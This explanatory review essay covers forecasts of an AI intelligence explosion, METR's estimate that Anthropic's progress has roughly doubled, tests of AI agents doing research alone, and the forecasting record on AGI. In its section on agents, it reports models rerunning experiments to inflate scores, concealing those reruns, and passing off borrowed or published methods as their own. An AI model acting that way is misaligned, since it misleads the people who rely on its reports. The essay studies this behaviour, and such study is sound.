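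Ord concludes that growth can be faster than exponential without producing a singularity. In continuous equations this happens only in special cases, such as when the rate of change is *A* log *A*. In loops with a minimum generation time, it normally happens when each turn increases *A* by a larger percentage than the last. If *A* grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the next and so on, it will be about 310 times its starting value after a year. It will keep growing faster but never become infinite, although the usual equation would suggest that a singularity was coming.

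Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if there is one, to go through several phases. Growth would begin at the rate that human researchers can sustain. It would speed up as AI took over the research and shortened the time between generations, then settle into a much faster exponential once that time could shrink no further. Finally, it would level off as AI approached some limit, perhaps of its training data or its basic design. Nobody can say whether that limit is far above human ability or, if the method has serious weaknesses, not far above the starting point.

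This makes a mathematical singularity very unlikely, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expected infinite ability. Researchers use the equation because it may describe part of the rise well. More importantly, a singularity depends on the entire course of growth, so measuring the returns for a few years can't prove or rule out that one is coming. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, which are easier to observe.

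### The quantity that matters most

Tadepalli tried to find which uncertain number would be most useful to know when judging whether a self-sustaining acceleration is possible. He ran his model 200,000 times with varied plausible values, and both conditions held in 49% of the runs. He warns that this isn't a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all his other numbers together. When efficiency progress was in its slowest fifth, no runs led to an explosion. When it was in its fastest fifth, 85% did.

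But Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. If labour and experiments are strong complements, progress will hit a ceiling even if AI becomes more efficient very quickly. The most important disputed quantity is therefore how far better research can make up for a fixed supply of experiments. The dividing line is 1, and the two available estimates fall on opposite sides of it. If the true value is well above 1, the next thing to measure is the rate of efficiency progress.

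AI companies could measure this elasticity more directly than economists can from old payrolls and chip prices. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much progress they make. If a team with a tenth of the computing power made nearly as much progress by choosing its experiments well, that would be evidence that the elasticity is high. The test would be most informative if some of the teams also had many more AI researchers.

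A low elasticity would rule out a self-sustaining explosion but not a large acceleration. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the supply of computing power stayed fixed. Averaged over a year, progress could easily be more than three times the recent pace and might be more than ten times, but probably not 30 times without a fundamentally new approach. Forethought warns against trusting the exact numbers because the inputs are uncertain. Ord considers a simpler case, in which AI makes research ten times faster and the speed-up never increases. The growth curve would keep its shape, without an explosion or singularity, but companies and governments would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

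## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup comes from AI. In two tests from 2026, AI agents working alone still did poor research.

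### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, ending on 29 October, and together did the work of about 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. One researcher received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict checked that researcher's work.

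The estimate of "about twice" rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more capable line of models, and no lasting change of pace. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well.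 How much of the gain was a jump matters because only a faster rate keeps adding to the lead.

The index covers only tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result, and models can do better on these than in real work. In a trial described in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. METR says the link between its figures and wider ability is uncertain.

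METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore can't check the rest of the reasoning and have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a believable reason. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

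Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

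Two other findings fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported in April that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models. When METR included every developer's models, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, as one would expect if other developers had sped up earlier. METR suggests instead that the figures for Anthropic's older models may be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Reinforcement learning seems to explain the late start well. The redacted evidence was supposed to show whether AI then became the main cause.

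### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and automated research, rather than extra computing power, must plausibly be the reason.

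Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

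In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. METR had also criticized the previous risk report in May 2026. It found that Anthropic relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

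Early in November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, since expected progress counts, but the announcement is largely a company's forecast about itself and shouldn't be treated as a second measurement alongside METR's estimate. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, interprets METR's figures as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Her interpretation depends on progress on well-specified tasks being a fair guide to overall progress.

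### What agents achieve alone

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could do a research project from start to finish. Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI, and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

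The human method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems, a model receives a single number for each attempt, such as 1 if its program works and 0 if it doesn't. The number doesn't show which part of the program was wrong. The paper's method also uses written feedback, such as error messages, and turns it into a much more detailed training signal without a stronger model as a teacher.

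Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded gains that broke the rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Suppose a useless method scores 60% on average, and luck typically moves a run two points up or down. The best of ten runs would then average about 63%. The models' working notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Both also presented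 borrowed ideas as new. A company using such agents would need people to check every result, which would cancel part of the time saved.

Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human paper in training, so the test no longer measured invention. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several failed experiments. Even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, the model fell short of the original result. Implementing a known idea was therefore difficult for the models, as well as coming up with one. This was a single task, though, and a score on one training method is weak evidence of how models would do on another.

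In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for experiments and full web access to answer each question. Those researchers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

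The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The research directions were sensible and close to the ones the authors had chosen. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both stopped after spending less than half of the money for the model.

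The agents also received good criticism. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, never received an acceptance, and heard many of the objections that the authors later raised. They responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Anonymous review has problems too. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. Kirgis and colleagues also list cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as how fast a small language model trains.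 The agents were weak at judging what was worth doing and when it was finished.

### How a tenfold speed-up can less than double research

METR's finding is consistent with these failures, because research goes faster when a person chooses the idea, hands the programming to an agent and judges the result, even if the agent would have failed alone. METR found the same division of labour at Anthropic, where AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life".

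Suppose a project takes ten days, five spent writing and running code and five spent deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, that part takes half a day. The other work still takes five days, so the project takes 5.5 days and is only 1.8 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, and the table applies it to other shares of the work.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Whole project, if that share goes 10 times faster | Whole project, if that share becomes instant |
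| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 75% | 3.1 times faster | 4 times faster |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 95% | 6.9 times faster | 20 times faster |

The table assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, but researchers use more code when it is easier to produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code a day to its software as in 2021–2024. If half the work had been coding and the mix had stayed the same, the amount of code could at most have doubled. So either researchers now write much more code for each idea, or the new code is longer or less useful.

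Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumes that the new code is as good as the old and concludes that researchers are more than twice as productive. For example, if code and other work count equally and one can partly replace the other, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Others at METR disagree. The amount of code is also a poor measure of whether the research was worth doing.

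Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to a roughly tenfold increase in research labour. Better software and more computing power for training both contribute to AI progress. If each contributed half and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Software progress in turn needs experiments as well as researchers. If the two count equally and the supply of experiments doesn't speed up, tripling software progress takes nine times as much research labour, because √9 = 3. Cotra allows a range of four to nine, then raises it to about ten because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up.

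Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve, but this is weak support because METR warned in its May review that people answer such surveys inaccurately. As the table shows, if a tenth of the work still went at the human pace, AI would have to do the rest instantly to achieve a tenfold gain in labour. Such a gain is hard to reconcile with the finding that agents couldn't tell when their own papers were inadequate. Anthropic's internal models may be better than those that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested, or AI may help people make judgements that it can't yet make alone.

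Labour may also not have had to increase so much. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training the final models, but that is separate from computing power for experiments. In Cotra's example, tripling both labour and the supply of experiments would be enough, because √(3 × 3) = 3. Tadepalli concludes that counting this extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

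A feedback loop that needs more chips at every step can go no faster than factories and data centres can supply them. So it matters whether a speedup comes from AI itself or from additional chips, even if AI could be credited with both because it was the reason for buying the chips.

### What would show a self-sustaining loop

METR's result is *accelerated* progress in Thorstad's sense, meaning that progress moved to a higher rate. It doesn't show that the rate will keep rising, or that it would last if Anthropic stopped adding chips and staff. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Davidson thinks that doubling the pace without running short of experiments rules out the most pessimistic views about computing power, though shortages could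 still appear later. If Tadepalli is right that the supply of experiments also grew, the conclusion about computing power is less secure.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how rigorously METR tested for them.

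The most informative measurement would track software progress while chips and staff stay fixed. A company could record how much less computing power each new generation of models needs to reach the same level of ability, and how long that improvement took. If each doubling of efficiency took no longer than the last, with the same number of people and experiments, AI would be sustaining the pace by itself. If the doublings came steadily faster, growth would be explosive for as long as that continued. If they slowed, extra chips or staff must have contributed to the acceleration.

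A company could test on a small scale whether better AI speeds up AI research. It could give two similar teams the same fixed supply of chips for a year, and let the first use each new model as it appeared while the second kept the model it started with. If the first team's lead grew, that would show that better AI was speeding up research without extra chips. The teams would have to work on ideas that matter at full scale, or the result might not apply to the largest models.

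Tracking the share of AI research that still needs people would also be useful. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5. The ratings are its staff's judgements so far, but repeating them would show whether the remaining human work is shrinking or the same few tasks remain hard to automate.

Existing tests are becoming less useful for measuring this speedup. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index, which could hide further acceleration. Research questions with unpublished answers don't run out in the same way, but each is a fair test only of models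 trained before its answer appears.

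## What do forecasters expect, and how good is their record?

Kelly wrote in 2017 that no measure of AI ability was growing exponentially. That may have been true of the measures available then, but METR has since produced one that is growing exponentially, using models from 2019 onward. This measure, the time horizon, is the length of software task that an AI completes half the time. According to the philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, it has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024.

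### How time horizons work

The length of a task is how long it takes a skilled person, not how long the AI spends on it. METR, which publishes running estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, times people on a set of tasks, has each model attempt them, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has the form

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*b*,

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is one hour and *b* is 1. The model then has even odds on a one-hour task and odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 15-minute task, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. If *b* were 2, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

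Small differences in the doubling time have large effects on forecast dates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. The table shows when the best models would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, if growth continued at a constant rate from there.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | Mid-2030 |
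| 4 months | 8 times | Mid-2028 |
| 3 months | 16 times | End of 2027 |

METR can't check such dates yet because its tasks are too short. In March it reported having only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent rate.

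The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR introduced a larger set in January 2026, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89 without any change in the models. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes drawing conclusions about AGI from just 14 tasks in the range of task lengths that mattered in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve.

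The formula itself adds some error. If a model fails a few very easy tasks, the fitted curve becomes too flat, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR found that reasonable alternatives would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to a factor of two. None of these problems could have created the trend, because horizons have grown from seconds to hours, a factor of thousands. But they make it hard to tell whether growth has sped up recently, or by how much.

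A more serious objection is that real work may not follow the same curve. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would lag 15 to 20 months behind the benchmark. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October, so the gap widened. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but they are a good reason not to read the last column of the table as a prediction about jobs.

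Progress outside software also looks slower. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how well AI did over 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Because percentages stop at 100, exponential growth is easier to measure in odds. The odds of success rose from 1.5 to about 2.3, a pace that doubles them in around two years. The gains were spread broadly across tasks instead of arriving in sudden jumps. If they continue, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at a quality that is only just sufficient.

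### Forecasts that were too slow

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models from two companies did so in July 2025. Events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so one such miss proves little, though a run of misses in the same direction would be stronger evidence.

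Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found a run of underestimates. He included his own forecasts, which were mostly more optimistic about AI than other people's.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
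| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realized that on benchmarks like these, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

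AI has sometimes nearly reached a forecast level months early. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

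The largest surprise was in mathematics. In 2023, AI researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, VentureBeat reported. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. When over 1,000 researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, their median date was about 2054, slightly later than the 2023 estimate. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that it would happen soon, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

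In September 2026, AI solved one of the problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, and independent checkers have verified the proof. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. Williams calls it perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

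This result is strong evidence against the claim that AI can only rearrange what people already know. It is weaker evidence about generality, because mathematical answers can be checked, which makes it much easier to train models on mathematics than on management or nursing. Alpöge also worked with the model, so the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

Some forecasts have been accurate. When Epoch AI graded a set of predictions for the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research skills, slightly low on computer use, and 20 percentage points low on hacking. In 2016, AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after the arrival of ChatGPT, judges their overall record "just right".

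### Forecasts that were too fast

Confident predictions of AGI have failed since the field began. *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 statement that machines would, within twenty years, be capable of "doing any work a man can do". In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Moravec, whose 2028 date Kelly recently praised, wrote in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

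AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only the one about an Olympiad medal had come true. Geoffrey Hinton had wrongly expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so a success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

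In *AI 2027*, the best-known fast forecast, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but it was not their median. Someone could, for example, give 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, and still think the event will probably come later. The scenario was unusually specific, so it could be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

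Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how soon it would take over people's roles. AI revenue, however, grew faster than most of them expected. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who learned in 2022 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 might well have expected the economy to change more than it has.

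People also tend to be overconfident in either direction. Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer, including one for how well AI would do in programming contests by 2027. The ranges were so narrow and so different from one another that no outcome could make more than half of them right.

### What forecasters expect now

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predict two events in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical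 occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A third set of forecasts comes from the 2,778 researchers who answered AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Who, and when | Event | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
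| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Expert panel, April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, April to May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
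| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 50% by 2116 |

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has about doubled. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. Several simple extrapolations now give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The median date was February 2027 in the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate, and later in the runs that also matched a smaller speedup in May.

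They acknowledge that their model failed badly. They read METR's report as implying that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, and even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. They then treated the estimate as a fact and discarded the model runs that didn't fit it. But when a measurement is this surprising, they should doubt it somewhat too, not only the model. If the true speedup is near the bottom of METR's range, or AI caused less of it than METR thinks, the group's dates for 2027 lose their main support.

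Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. These predictions are about very different events, and neither is about when AGI will arrive.

The panel's median of 2050 differs from a plain forecast of AGI in two ways. Members had to say when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and experts could argue for years after it arrived, so the date may be later than a plain forecast would give. The date also applies only if AGI comes before 2100, which members gave an 80% chance, and this condition makes it earlier. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not 50%. The survey closed half a year before METR's report and most of the mathematics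 results.

People often argue against AGI by citing a survey in a March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is a useful record of opinion at that time, but it doesn't bear much on today's systems, because reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents have since contributed a great deal alongside larger models. The respondents were also judging only one route to AGI, and some may have expected another to work.

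### Why the wording matters

The median dates for the two 2023 questions were 69 years apart, although the questions seem to ask for nearly the same thing. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. Perhaps researchers pictured isolated tasks when answering one question, and the whole job of a surgeon or judge, including its responsibilities and personal contact, when answering the other. Whatever the reason, they would have to change at least one of the two dates if they thought it through.

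AI Impacts also asked some researchers for the chance of an event by a fixed year, and others for the year by which the event would reach a fixed probability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that such changes in framing can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts must also choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. When he pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, the median expert gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

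A published figure sometimes measures something different from what people think it does. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The experts' average answer, 23%, was then published as the chance of rapid progress. But the average could be 23% even if every expert was certain that most of the panel would choose a different description.

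Sarma and colleagues accept that much of the disagreement comes from definitions, and from people dating different stages: a working system, its use in business, or its effects on society. They make two points in reply to the conclusion, suggested by LeCun's view of general intelligence, that AGI is therefore not a coherent thing to forecast. First, people with similar training in the same organisation still disagree when they look at the same data, so definitions can't be the whole problem. Second, the dates have moved earlier under several definitions. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116.

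The second point shows that forecasters are responding to something, but not that they are right, because one exciting year can shift everyone's answers together. According to AI Impacts, the forecast date for machines doing every task had moved by only about a year between 2016 and 2022, and ChatGPT arrived between the last two surveys. The objection is weaker against forecasts like those of Lifland and colleagues, who don't need a theory of general intelligence to say whether a company would give up its human researchers. That question is still hard to settle by observation, since no company is likely to run the experiment.

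### A date for AGI is not a date for a singularity

Survey respondents treat AGI, which is a level of ability, differently from a singularity, which depends on the rate of progress afterwards. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. When they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the forecasters' estimate rose only to 18%. Most of them therefore expected that even AI this good at research would probably not triple the pace of progress.

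The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Experts gave a 35% chance to an effect as large as electricity's, 24% to one as large as agriculture's, and 11% to one as large as the rise of humans. Only the last resembles a singularity. If we use the panel's dates the same way as before, the chance of AGI by 2039 is about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. The two questions aren't strictly comparable, but the panel seems to think AGI could arrive without changing history as much as the rise of humans did.

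For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The difference could reflect either knowledge or bias, because company researchers see unpublished results but also have reasons to believe in their employers' importance. Despite this disagreement, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

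Direct forecasts of a singularity usually extend a growth curve until it becomes vertical. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this method to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 used the doubling rate of coal output as a proxy for technological progress in general. He later extended his law of acceleration to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil later allowed for each technology to level off, but assumed a steeper curve would always follow. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about transformative AI rest largely on such beliefs about history rather than on technical knowledge. That was truer in Adams's time than it is now, because researchers can at least try to measure whether AI research is speeding up and why.

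### Responsible scepticism

Williams divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three predictions. The first is that AI will automate most AI research within a few years and greatly speed it up. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each prediction covers both the direction of change and its speed and scale.

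He is broadly sympathetic to responsible doubts about all three. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving fast, doesn't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. His examples include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. His first reason for doubt, like Thorstad's, is that such an extraordinary prediction needs extraordinary evidence.

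The forecasting record gives this reason mixed support. Cautious forecasts did well on GDP and employment, but caution made the superforecasters badly wrong about mathematics. Williams thinks the record on capabilities favours the believers. He also argues that the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and change more gradual, not that AI is heading towards a different outcome.

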